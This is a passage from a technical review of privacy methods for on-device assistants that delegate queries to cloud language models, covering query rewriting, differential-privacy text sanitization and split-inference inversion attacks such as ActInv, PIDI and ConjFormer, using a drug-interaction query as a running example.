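In the Okafor query, the rewriter can remove the names but must keep both drugs. Deciding what to remove is harder if the user adds, "I'm 71 and have kidney disease", because both facts affect whether tramadol is safe and both make the user easier to identify. The rewriter could replace 71 with "over 65", but it shouldn't remove the kidney disease, even though removing it would improve k-anonymity. If the user isn't willing to reveal an essential fact, the only safe choice is to answer on the device.

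### Sending some sentences and keeping others

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, don't rewrite at all. Their system splits a query into sentences, and a small network decides which model handles each one. The local model then combines the two sets of answers. The network first learns a cautious rule, which keeps every sentence with a private item on the device. It then learns from a reward that allows some leaks:

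reward = success − 5 · leakage²

Success is 1 if the final answer is at least as good as the remote model's answer to the full query, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is 0.2 for a leakage of 20% and 1.25 for a leakage of 50%. If the task would otherwise fail, the network still gains by revealing up to about 45% of the private items. Squaring the leakage discourages large leaks in particular. With an unsquared penalty, 16% of test queries leaked more than four fifths of their private items, compared with 1% with the squared one.

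The researchers tested the system on PAPILLON's data and on 204 patient messages from Med-PCD, a medical dataset they made by having GPT-5 insert names, clinics, dates and record numbers into anonymised conversations between patients and doctors. With Llama-3.1-8B on the device, they report the following.

| Method | PAPILLON data: quality | PAPILLON data: leakage | Med-PCD: quality | Med-PCD: leakage |
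|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% | 82.0% | 9.2% |
| Privacy-R1 | 86.1% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 5.1% |

On PAPILLON's data, the difference in quality is one or two queries. The comparison with a local model alone is also unreliable. Hui and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B a score of 71.8% without remote help, but the PAPILLON team reported that number for their untuned pipeline, which did use a remote model. They scored the local model alone at 81.5%. Hui and colleagues' figures for three other local models also match the untuned pipeline, so Privacy-R1 probably improves on local answers by less than its results table suggests.

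The example query shows the limit of choosing which whole sentences to send. "Dr Okafor at Northgate Clinic put me on citalopram" contains both names and one of the drugs. If the device sends that sentence, the provider gets the names, but if the device withholds it, the remote model receives "Can I take tramadol with it?" with nothing to show that "it" means citalopram. Rewriting can keep the drug and remove the names, which choosing whole sentences can't do. Choosing sentences should work better on long messages in which the private details and the question are in different sentences.

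Privacy is harder to protect with AI agents, because they read files as they work and each call to the cloud may include what they have read so far. EC²-Bench, a set of office-style tasks from Huang, Liu and colleagues, measures this exposure in 100 of its 128 tasks. The researchers marked the sensitive information already in the files, added realistic fake sensitive items, and counted how much of this information reached the cloud model at any point during a task.

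None of the four methods in the comparison rewrites the text, so the results show how much an agent exposes when it only chooses when to call the cloud. With Qwen3.7-Plus representing the stronger device models of the future, average completion scores ranged from 73 to 77, while exposure ranged from 13% to 79%. Exposure was highest when the device's model asked the cloud for advice. The same method exposed only 6% with the weakest device model, which sent about half as much text to the cloud. Better device models may therefore not improve privacy on their own, because a capable agent can get further into a task, read more files and ask better-informed questions about them.

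The lowest figure, 13%, is an average from a method that chooses one model for the whole task before the agent starts. Most tasks then stay on the device and expose nothing, but any task that goes to the cloud probably exposes nearly everything, as the cloud-only runs did. A user with one very sensitive task would care more about where that task goes than about the average.

### Many queries from one account

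PAPILLON, DelegateCI-Bench and Privacy-R1 all score each query in isolation. EC²-Bench adds up exposure over a whole task, but not across tasks. Providers can link queries by account, and sometimes have good reasons to. Anthropic explains its 30-day rule for Mythos-class models by noting that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Comparing a user's queries in the same way could reveal an illness or a job that no single query discloses.

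The midwife in Millbrook might ask about night-shift rules for midwives on Monday, a local plumber on Wednesday and citalopram on Friday. Each query includes only the details needed to answer it, so a perfect rewriter would leave all three unchanged. Together, they contain nearly all of the description that matched 0.5 people on average. Contextual integrity, at least in the form that Huang, Cao and Yang use, has no rule against this accumulation of details, and they list linking across queries as a limitation.

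Small leaks also add up. Suppose the user mentions Dr Okafor in 20 queries and the rewriter misses the name 7.5% of the time, independently in each. The chance that the provider sees it at least once is

1 − 0.925²⁰ ≈ 79%

A real rewriter would probably make the same decision about the same name most of the time, so the chance that it misses the name at least once could be much lower or close to 100%. After a single miss, the provider can attach the name to every other query from the account.

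There is a little evidence on how inference improves with more history. In Zaman and Garimella's study, when the model settled on the right age group, it typically needed about 70% of the user's messages. This suggests that age becomes clear gradually, from many small clues. The study did not test rewritten queries, so it doesn't show how much rewriting would prevent this inference.

A device could keep a private record of what it has already revealed to each provider, and estimate k for the whole record before it sends anything new. It might then answer the citalopram question locally because the provider already knows about the job and the town. This would need better estimates of k than Li, Yu and Hirschberg have so far, and the device would have to refuse some queries that look harmless alone. The record would also be a detailed profile of the user, so anyone who got into the device could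 read in one place the details that rewriting was meant to keep separate.

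## Replacing names and details at random under differential privacy

A local model that rewrites a query is not guaranteed to catch every name. If the device replaces sensitive items at random, differential privacy can provide a guarantee, because the privacy budget ε sets how often the true item gets through. But the guarantee only limits how much the provider's beliefs can change, so it helps less when the provider can already guess the item.

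Random replacement also makes some answers wrong. Replacing a doctor's name does no harm if the answer doesn't depend on it, but replacing a drug's name can ruin a question about two drugs. Strict privacy settings also tend to garble longer texts, and keeping those texts readable often requires an ε so large that the formal guarantee means little.

### How AVEC replaces an item

In AVEC, the local agent first sets a budget for the query, based on how sensitive it is, how confident the device is of answering it alone, and how much the user has already asked. The translation agent then looks for names, identifiers, dates and similar items, using text patterns or named-entity recognition (software that labels the names of people, places and organisations). It replaces each item by k-way randomised response, which draws from a list of k options that includes the true one:

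Pr[the true item stays] = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

Pr[a particular other item replaces it] = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1)

The first probability is e^ε times the second, the largest ratio that differential privacy allows. AVEC uses the binary version (k = 2) for the delegation bit. Gaikwad used lists of 8 to 64 options in the simulation.

| ε | True item stays, k = 8 | True item stays, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind draw) | 12.5% | 1.56% |
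| 0.05 | 13.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 28% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% |
| 6.3 | 99% | 90% |

In the Okafor query, the agent could change the doctor and the clinic without affecting the answer, and the device could put the real names back afterwards. Changing a drug, however, can change the answer. If the agent also treats medicines as sensitive and draws from a list of 64 at ε = 1, "citalopram" stays in the query 4% of the time, and both drugs stay about once in 580 queries. The provider might instead receive "Can I take tramadol with amoxicillin?" and reply that the two are usually fine together. That answer would be reasonable for an antibiotic but dangerous for someone taking citalopram. The device can discard the answer because it has swapped the drug, but it can't work out the right answer from it.

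To keep each drug 90% of the time, the device needs an ε of about 6.3, which lets the provider's odds change by a factor of more than 500. The device has no reason to keep the true names, since a fixed placeholder or a name drawn without regard to the true one gives the same answer. k-way randomised response therefore seems to have few good uses here, because a small ε ruins any answer that depends on the item, and ε might as well be zero when the answer doesn't depend on it.

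### What the provider can still guess

Gaikwad states that nobody can recover an item more often than e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), which is 4.1% for k = 64 and ε = 1. The proof relies on the symmetry of randomised response, but the bound also requires the provider to start out believing that every option on the list is equally likely, which is rarely the case.

Suppose earlier messages from the same account make the provider 50% sure that the user takes citalopram. If a query masked at ε = 1 then contains "citalopram", the provider should be 73% sure. If it contains another drug instead, the provider should still be about 49% sure. Even if the provider ignored the masked query and always guessed citalopram, it would be right half the time, far above the supposed ceiling.

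The correct limit depends on π, the probability that the provider gave the item beforehand:

highest possible probability afterwards = e^ε · π / (e^ε · π + 1 − π)

Gaikwad's formula is the special case π = 1/k. Differential privacy still guarantees that the odds never grow by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.05, the provider's 50% could rise to only 51%, so the provider would learn almost nothing from the masked query.

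Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best attack on word replacement for an attacker who knows the method. The attacker scores each possible original word by multiplying how common it is, how likely it is to produce the observed replacement, and how well it fits the surrounding text, then guesses the word with the highest score. Their practical version estimates these probabilities from 1,000 sentences similar to the victim's. On film reviews protected by the CusText+ method at ε = 4, it recovered about half of the sensitive tokens.

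The guarantee also covers only the items that the detector finds. In *LLM-Redactor*'s synthetic tests, a standard detector left 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names unchanged. Adding random word replacement at ε = 4 didn't help. On text full of personal details, the share that leaked fully or partly was 15.3% without the replacement and 17.6% with it.

A missed item also weakens the formal privacy guarantee. In *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025), the bound for two neighbouring words rises from ε to ε + ln(1/p) when the software treats only one of them as sensitive. Here p is the chance that it replaces a non-sensitive word. If p is 1%, the bound rises by 4.6. AVEC never replaces undetected items, so p is zero and no finite bound holds. If its detector recognises "Okafor" but misses a rarer surname, AVEC has no formal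 guarantee for that pair of names.

### A budget rule with too much noise

The local agent proposes a budget for each query with this rule:

Δε = ε_base · S · (1 − C) · F + η

Here ε_base is 0.05 in the high-privacy setting and 0.10 in the medium one. S is the query's sensitivity, and C is the device's confidence that it can answer alone; both run from 0 to 1. F is e^(−n/5), where n measures the length of the session, so later queries get a smaller budget. The last term, η, is random noise that stops the budget from revealing something about the query. The agent then caps the result at what remains of the user's total budget, which starts between 1 and 2.

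Suppose the Okafor query opens a session with S = 0.9 and C = 0.3. In the high-privacy setting and without noise, its budget is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.03. A harmless query with S = 0.1 would get about 0.0035. The more sensitive query gets weaker protection, which seems backwards. The difference hardly matters, because even the largest possible budget, 0.10, leaves an item unchanged only 1.7% of the time when k is 64. Ten queries would also use less than 0.5 in total, so the cap would never apply.

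Gaikwad draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, with a scale of 0.3/0.01 = 30. Half of the draws are larger than 21 in magnitude, while the number they are added to is at most 0.10. As a result, the proposed budget is negative about half the time, and about 47% of the time it is larger than the user's whole allowance, even if that is 2 and none of it has been spent. Only 2% to 3% of proposals fall in between.

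The rule for negative budgets isn't stated. If the agent treats them as zero, the first query has a roughly even chance of getting nothing or the entire allowance, and sensitivity barely affects which. Once a query gets the entire allowance, nothing is left for later ones.

Reducing the noise would not fix the rule. The noise scale assumes that changing one protected item could alter the proposal by up to 0.3, but with these settings the proposal can't change by more than 0.10. A noise scale of 0.01 would keep the proposals meaningful, but the privacy guarantee for a change of 0.10 would then have an ε of 10, a hundred times the largest budget. It would be simpler to give every delegated query the same budget, which reveals nothing about the query and needs no noise.

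The simulation was unlikely to expose these problems because it used no real model and so produced no answers that could be wrong. The software labelled each response by how heavily AVEC had masked the query, so an answer about the wrong drug would count as "highly privatized". Gaikwad logged the budget each query used but doesn't report the values.

Part of the reported saving may also come from the simulator's settings. It multiplies the remote model's figures by 0.4 to 0.6 for heavily masked queries and by about 1 for unmasked ones. If those figures include cost and delay, as the description suggests, the simulator is set to make heavily masked queries cheaper and faster.

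### Numbers that can be slightly wrong

Random replacement works better for numbers, because a nearby number often leads to the same advice. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of sensitive item. For names, card numbers and phone numbers, the model's answer depends only on the format, so the device encrypts each one into a fake item of the same format and decrypts it when it appears in the answer. For ages, salaries and prices, the answer depends on the value, so the device adds noise to the number.

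The noise satisfies metric differential privacy, a looser guarantee that weakens as two values get further apart:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the values. At ε = 1, an age of 71 would stay 71 about a quarter of the time and land within three years about 83% of the time. The provider would struggle to tell 71 from 72, but could easily tell it from 31. For a question about tramadol that is roughly what the user needs, since the advice depends on being old rather than on being exactly 71.

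Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report translations almost as good as those of unprotected text, and 100% accuracy when a model looked up facts in documents. These tasks suit the method because names don't affect a translation and small errors in a bank balance rarely change which accounts exceed $2,000. The team excludes prompts whose wording reveals something private, such as a user's mental health.

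Drug names don't fit either category well. The answer depends on which drug the user names, and drugs have no natural measure of distance, as ages do. The device could draw replacements from a short list of similar antidepressants, and because many of them also raise serotonin, the warning about tramadol would often still apply. The provider would still learn that the user takes an antidepressant, and whoever wrote the list would need to know in advance which drugs interact in the same way.

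### Asking about the same thing again

Budgets add up across queries, so AVEC caps the total at 1 to 2, which keeps the total change in the provider's odds below a factor of 7.4 however many queries the user sends. The cap has to last as long as the provider can link the account's queries. A user who used up a new budget of 2 every week would reach a total of 20 after ten weeks, which allows a factor of nearly 500 million.

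Simple addition assumes that every query leaks as much as it possibly could. AVEC uses Rényi accounting, which measures a weighted average of the leakage instead. A number called the order, α, sets how much weight the worst outcomes get. These averages also add up from query to query, and the device then converts the total into an ordinary budget by accepting a small probability of failure, δ:

ε_total = (sum of the Rényi costs) + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

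The device can use whichever α gives the smallest total ε. For ten replacements of one item from a list of 64, each at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 1, while Rényi accounting gives about 0.5 with δ at one in a million. For ten randomised delegation bits at the same ε, Rényi accounting does no better than addition. For 1,000 bits, it reduces the total from 100 to about 22, which still offers no meaningful protection.

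Gaikwad also claims a stronger privacy guarantee because the device delegates only some of its queries. Differential privacy allows this, through what is called amplification by subsampling, when a procedure picks records at random and the observer can't tell which ones it picked. AVEC picks queries by their content, and the provider knows which ones it received, so the stronger guarantee doesn't seem to apply.

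Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured how much a provider gains from repeated questions. They invented small businesses with known prices and costs and had each one ask 16 questions about the same product. The attacker knew the masking method and the typical figures for each trade, and tried to estimate the product's profit margin to within five percentage points. Using the typical figures alone, the attacker succeeded in 20% of cases.

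With Prϵϵmpt's released code at ε = 2, the attacker succeeded 19% of the time after one question and 51% after 16. At ε = 0.5, the success rate rose by only 8 percentage points over the 16 questions. A test on single queries would have suggested a safe margin at either setting.

The researchers also found a flaw in the released code. It sets the range for the noisy value based on the true value, so 99 can become 2 but 100 can't. A provider that sees 2 can therefore rule out 100, so the code has no finite ε across that boundary.

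One remedy is to reuse randomness. Li and colleagues tested this on another method, which replaces numbers but preserves their order. Over 16 questions, the attacker's success rate rose by 30 percentage points when the device drew a new secret mapping each time, and by 0.6 points when it reused one mapping.

AVEC has the same weakness if it draws a new replacement for every query. At ε = 3 and k = 64, 20 queries about Dr Okafor would contain the true name about five times on average, and each of the other names about 0.24 times. If the device always used the same false name, the replacements in further queries would reveal nothing more about the real one. But the provider could then see which queries concern the same doctor, and the details in those queries might identify the doctor anyway.

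### Randomising the whole text

Some methods avoid relying on a detector by randomising much more of the text. CusText gives each word a small set of possible replacements, which keeps the meaning closer to the original (*SharedRequest*, 2026). DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the whole text and adds randomness to the model's choice of each token.

The privacy budgets for such methods get very large because each word adds to the total. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of restaurant and shop reviews that average 209 words. At ε = 1 per word, the budget for an average review is over 200, which allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of about 10⁹⁰ between one original review and another.

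Text can lose its meaning even with a large privacy budget (ε). *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) shows sentences that DP-Prompt rewrote at different values of ε. At ε = 35, the output was gibberish. At ε = 65, a sentence about an upcoming medical treatment in Munich became "I will go to Munich." The paraphrase happened to remove the medical fact, along with what the user would have wanted help with.

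Comparisons on question answering are also discouraging. On medical questions, *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) found that local differential privacy leaked the least of the defences it compared but made the answers much less useful. On multiple-choice questions, *DP-GTR* (2025) balanced privacy and usefulness more steadily than DP-Prompt. Its rewrites shared about 30% of their words with the original, and the model answered 55% to 60% of the questions correctly. Some of its best results used GPT-3.5, which runs in the cloud, to rewrite the questions, so a user who copied that set-up would send the original question to OpenAI.

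Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026) tried a more promising method in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*. It applies randomised response to each character, choosing from 94 letters, digits and symbols, and then asks the remote model to repair the text before working on it. They expected the model to restore common words from context but fail on rare ones, such as surnames and record numbers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on medical records.

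| ε per character | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 5 | 6% | 43% |
| 5.5 | 18% | 70% |
| 6 | 34% | 83% |
| 6.5 | 64% | 89% |

At ε = 5.5, summaries of the repaired records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. A second attempt at repair raised the share of sensitive words restored from 18% to only 19%.

The formal guarantee gives little protection at this setting. A six-letter name uses a privacy budget of 33, and it stays private mainly because the model can't guess it. Batan Arachchige and colleagues intend this, and it might work well for the Okafor query. The model could probably restore a damaged "citalopram", because few other words look like it, but it might turn a damaged "Okafor" into some other surname.

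But a provider that wanted the name could compare the damaged word with a list of local doctors, and perhaps only one would fit. The researchers tested ordinary repair by a language model without such a list. The method also deliberately leaves common words readable, so it would do little to hide "kidney disease".

### Using language models to undo the changes

In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of original and randomised text and asked them to restore other randomised text. At ε = 12, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-4o 91%. The models had probably seen the original texts in training, and the researchers attribute the results to that. A private query that a user has just written should be harder to restore, so these figures are only weak evidence about delegation.

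Meisenbacher and colleagues ran a similar attack on four word-replacement methods, with mixed results. When GPT-4o mini repaired reviews randomised by a method called SanText at ε = 1 per word, their similarity to the original meaning rose from 0.42 to 0.62. But the repair also made the writers harder to identify, probably because GPT-4o mini replaced their style with its own. A classifier trained on randomised reviews picked the right author out of ten 83% of the time before the repair and 69% afterwards. When Gemini 2.0 Flash did the repair, however, a classifier trained on ordinary reviews improved from 43% to 58%.

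For a delegated query, the gain in meaning probably matters more than the loss of style, because the provider usually knows whose account it is and wants to learn what the user said. The researchers suggest that users run the repair themselves before releasing a text, which uses no extra privacy budget as long as the repairing model sees only the randomised version. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) argues that rewriting without noise also has advantages, though the user then gives up the formal guarantee.

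## What the provider can recover when the model itself is split

Rewriting and random replacement both send the provider readable text. In split inference, the device runs the model's first layers and uploads only the resulting activations, which are lists of numbers that look meaningless. A provider that has a copy of the device's layers can usually reconstruct the query almost exactly from these activations. The more promising defences keep part of the model secret from the provider, which is hard when the provider supplied the model or anyone can download it.

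In joint decoding, the large model sees only a public question, while a small local model also sees private text. This method leaks the private text less directly. About half of the important words in that text appear among the predictions the provider can see, but the published test doesn't show how many of them the provider could have guessed from the question alone.

### What the device sends

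Let E be the model's embedding table, with one row of D numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For a query of n tokens, the device looks up n rows to get h₀ and uploads

h = F_device(h₀)

where F_device stands for all of the device's layers together. Both h₀ and h have n rows of D numbers.

Although h is meant to be unreadable, a provider that has the device's layers can use it to check guesses at the query. It runs the layers on a guessed query, and if the activations match h, the guess is probably right. It can't look up the meaning of each row in a table, because each layer mixes information between tokens, so the row for "citalopram" also depends on the words before it.

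### Different queries give different activations

Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different inputs never give the same activations, except under special settings of the model's weights that have zero probability of arising by chance. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) point out in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that the activations therefore contain exactly the same information as the text, so the only open question is how hard it is to recover the text.

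Nikolaou's team also built an attack, SipIt, that recovers one token at a time. This works because each row of h depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. An attacker who already knows "Can I take" can test candidates for the fourth token without knowing the fifth.

The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the activations of two queries are. They could differ only in the tenth decimal place, and rounding would erase the difference. The theorem also doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know F_device.

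Adding noise changes the problem. If the device adds Gaussian noise to h, any query could in principle have produced any upload, so there is no longer a single correct answer, and the provider has to ask which query is most likely. Suppose it has narrowed the query down to two equally likely versions, one with "Okafor" and one with "Mensah". If their activations are a distance g apart and the noise on each number has standard deviation σ, the provider's best guess is right with probability

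Φ(g / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the two versions differ in 4,096 numbers, each by only a tenth of σ. One of these numbers alone would let the provider guess correctly 52% of the time. Together they give g = 0.1σ × √4,096 = 6.4σ, and the provider is right 99.9% of the time. Noise can therefore hide every individual number quite well and still fail to hide the name.

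### ActInv: searching for the query

The provider can't test every possible query, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁸⁶ queries of 36 tokens. Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, avoids this by searching among embeddings instead of tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can change them a little at a time and see whether the match improves.

ActInv starts with n random rows from E and runs them through the device's layers. It measures the cosine distance between the result and the real activations, which depends on the angle between them, and adjusts the embeddings to reduce that distance. After 2,000 rounds, it has embeddings that nearly reproduce the upload:

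ĥ₀ = the embeddings that minimise distance(F_device(ĥ₀), h)

It then replaces each row of ĥ₀ with the token whose embedding is closest.

Fan and Wang tested this with five layers on the device. They used 805 general questions and instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset, averaging 36 tokens, and 7,321 patient-doctor exchanges from iCliniq, averaging 112 tokens. In the table, precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

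| Model | General: precision | General: recall | Medical: precision | Medical: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.7% | 92.3% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Falcon3-3B | 97.9% | 95.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The reconstruction has the same number of tokens as the original, so comparing them position by position would give equal precision and recall. The researchers probably counted distinct tokens instead. A separate word-order score was between 0.90 and 0.99 out of 1, so most of the tokens were also in the right order.

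The attack took about seven minutes per query on Qwen3-8B, using one high-end gaming graphics card. Fan and Wang elsewhere estimate 20 to 40 seconds for a 100-token query, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, but either is short enough for a provider to attack a query it cared about.

Running more layers on the device helps only a little. With half of Qwen3-0.6B's activations set to zero as a mild defence, recall on the general questions fell from 99% with two local layers to 70% with seven. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered text even from the last layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Their most thorough search recovered 97.5% of ten-token passages without error. In a direct comparison, SipIt's published code recovered all 100 passages and was much faster.

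Two details of the GPT-2 study make the attack look worse for users. Most of the mistakes were in common function words, and the attack recovered content words almost perfectly, so an attacker is more likely to miss "with" than "tramadol". The attacker can also detect its mistakes, unlike a provider that guesses someone's age from their writing style. If it runs the recovered tokens through the model, a correct reconstruction reproduces the activations almost exactly, while a wrong token causes a large mismatch from that position on.

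ActInv requires the exact weights of the device's layers. In an ordinary commercial service, the provider has these weights because it built the model and supplied the device's layers. If the model is open, anyone can download them. The provider lacks the exact weights only if the user changes the device's layers and keeps the changes secret.

### Noise and PriPert

Fan and Wang tested two simple defences: adding Gaussian noise to the activations and setting the smallest ones to zero. For PriPert, their own defence, they also set activations to zero but choose them more carefully. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 4.

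| Defence | Tokens recovered (recall) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at level 0.0001 | 98.5% | 3.16 |
| Noise at level 0.1 | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Noise at level 1 | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| Smallest 70% set to zero | 61.1% | 1.84 |
| PriPert, 70% set to zero | 14.5% | 2.63 |

Noise stopped the attack on this model only when it also ruined the answers. On Falcon3-1B, even the highest noise level did not stop it. ActInv still recovered 68% of the query tokens, although answers to the general questions scored only 0.53 out of 4.

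To find out why, Fan and Wang measured how much a small change in each layer's output alters the input that an attacker would infer from it. In all four models they examined, the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps inside each layer) did little to magnify such changes. Noise and the small errors left over from the search therefore tend to fade as the attacker works backwards. But the effect also depends on the direction of the change. In one part of Qwen3-0.6B, random changes shrank to about 0.9 times their original size on average, while changes in the most sensitive direction grew to 2.4 times theirs.

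PriPert uses this difference. The device calculates which activations most influence the inferred input and chooses which to set to zero to make the inversion as inaccurate as possible. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a high-end graphics card, compared with about one second for the simple defences, and would take longer on a phone.

The answers also get worse, mostly by becoming less complete. With half of the activations set to zero, completeness on the medical questions was 0.85 out of 4, compared with 1.64 under the weakest noise. An answer about tramadol that leaves out the interaction with citalopram could be dangerous even if everything in it is true.

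PriPert's privacy figures are probably too optimistic, because ActInv, the attack used in the test, doesn't adapt to it. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already adapts, since cosine distance ignores entries that are zero, but cosine distance doesn't fully ignore them. Suppose the device replaces a real value with 0 and uploads (1, 0), and the attacker's guess produces (1, 1). The guess matches the only value the device kept, but the cosine similarity is 0.71 instead of 1, so ActInv would move away from a guess that may be correct.

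A better attacker would compare only the entries that are not zero. PriPert leaves those entries unchanged, and half the numbers in each row are far more than an attacker needs to identify one token out of 150,000. The attacker could work through the query as SipIt does, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the remaining numbers exactly. Fan and Wang tested PriPert against three earlier attacks, the best of which still recovered 46% of the tokens, but they did not test it against SipIt. Their proof that PriPert forces a minimum error on any attacker assumes that the attacker inverts the altered activations as if they were genuine, which an attacker who tests tokens one by one doesn't do.

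### Keeping the answer on the device too

In the basic arrangement, the server chooses the answer's tokens and can read them. A device can avoid this by keeping the last layers as well as the first, so that the server runs only the middle of the model and never handles a token. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) shows that the provider can still recover both the query and the answer.

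An attack called PIDI assumes that the user has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on private data) and that the provider knows only the original public version of the device's layers. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The provider estimates the answer by running the output of its middle layers through the original last layers. It estimates the query by training a small model on 50 examples of similar text and the activations they produce.

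PIDI then improves both estimates with the same kind of search as ActInv. It searches in sections of 50 tokens, because searching for a long text all at once often fails. Across three models and three sets of financial, medical and general questions, the reconstructions had average BLEU scores of 0.80 to 0.985. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 1 is a perfect match. Without good starting estimates, the search scored between 0.002 and 0.31.

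Gu and colleagues also propose a defence, ADMI, which changes how the user fine-tunes the model. During training, it limits how much the uploaded activations reveal about the query and makes the last layers differ more from their public version. ADMI reduced PIDI's score to 0.07 or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and to 0.27 in the ninth. Differentially private noise on the activations left scores of 0.32 to 0.85.

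ADMI had little effect on answer quality in most tests, though for one model it cut the quality score on general questions from 0.22 to 0.16. The main drawback is that the user has to train the model together with the provider, which suits a hospital or a bank better than someone with a phone. The device and the provider also exchange signals computed from private data during training, and Gu and colleagues study only attacks made after training.

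### The claim about the embedding boundary

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) makes a stronger claim for keeping both ends of the model on the device. The device holds the embedding table and the first two and last two layers, and it selects the output tokens. The server never receives tokens or embeddings, and Cunningham says this makes reconstructing the input "computationally intractable without access to the embedding matrices".

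The paper's own experiment contradicts this. Cunningham trained a small network on about 880 examples to guess tokens from activations, without a copy of the embedding table.

| Layers on the device before the upload | Tokens guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

Always guessing common tokens would be right 3% to 5% of the time. The test set had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so the trend with depth is uncertain. The attack was also weak, as Cunningham acknowledges. It treated each token in isolation, without using the fact that "take tramadol with" is probably followed by another drug. If the app gives all its users the same local layers, the provider could install the app and generate as many examples as it wanted for training the attack.

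Cunningham's privacy analysis depends on the provider not having the device's layers, but the experiments used Mistral models that anyone can download. For those models, the provider could try to recover the query with an attack like ActInv. It could get the whole answer even more easily, without a search, by running the last two layers itself and picking the most likely token each time, as the system does.

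The paper suggests that users fine-tune the local layers to make them private, and says even modest changes should help. Gu and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since PIDI worked well against fine-tuned layers the attacker had never seen. To help, fine-tuning probably has to move the layers far from the public version, as ADMI does on purpose.

Other designs give the provider even more. In the system by Li and colleagues, the device uploads the embeddings before any layer has processed them. If the provider has the embedding table, it can subtract the part that encodes each token's position and find the token by looking up the nearest row. Li and colleagues keep some fine-tuned components on the device to make reconstruction harder, but say that this gives no formal guarantee.

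Splitting the model at the embedding boundary ensures that the query never leaves the device as text. This may help against accidental logging or an employee who browses stored requests, but it does little against a provider that tries to read the query.

### Secret rotations

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) presents ConjFormer, a system that hides each embedding x by multiplying it by the transpose of a secret matrix U. This rotates the embedding in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, changing every number but preserving all lengths and angles. The provider can't look up the rotated embedding in E because it doesn't know the rotation.

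The server's layers must then work on rotated input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, giving xWᵀ. Before using the service, the user replaces W with

Ŵ = O W Uᵀ

where O is another secret rotation. When the server receives xUᵀ, it computes

(xUᵀ) Ŵᵀ = x Uᵀ U Wᵀ Oᵀ = (xWᵀ) Oᵀ

This is the correct result, rotated by O. The same approach works for the whole model after a small change to how it rescales numbers between layers. The server returns a rotated output, and the device reverses the rotation and picks the next token, so the answer also stays hidden. Unlike noise, the rotation itself introduces no errors.

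The provider can try to find the rotation by comparing the altered weights with the public originals. Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested two such attacks on three sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B. The attacks weakened as the user fine-tuned the model, and after enough fine-tuning the correct token was among the attacker's ten best guesses at most 1.3% of the time. Without rotation, looking up the nearest embedding put the correct token in the top ten more than 35% of the time even after the same fine-tuning, so the protection depends on both rotation and heavy fine-tuning. If the user leaves the embedding table unchanged, the provider can identify nearly every token from the length of its embedding vector, which rotation doesn't alter.

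Repeated words are a bigger concern, and the tests don't cover them well. In models like Llama, a token's position doesn't affect its embedding, so "citalopram" gives the same rotated vectors every time the user types it. This amounts to a substitution cipher, in which each token has a fixed code. The provider could see that Monday's and Friday's queries share a word, and after many queries it could start to match the most frequent codes to the most frequent words. It could match them faster if it knew part of the text, such as an app's standard instructions.

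Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a key or knowing some of the text may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tried. They suggest further fine-tuning to make some of the statistics the provider has collected useless. Unlike encrypted computation, which has much higher overhead, ConjFormer offers no cryptographic guarantee.

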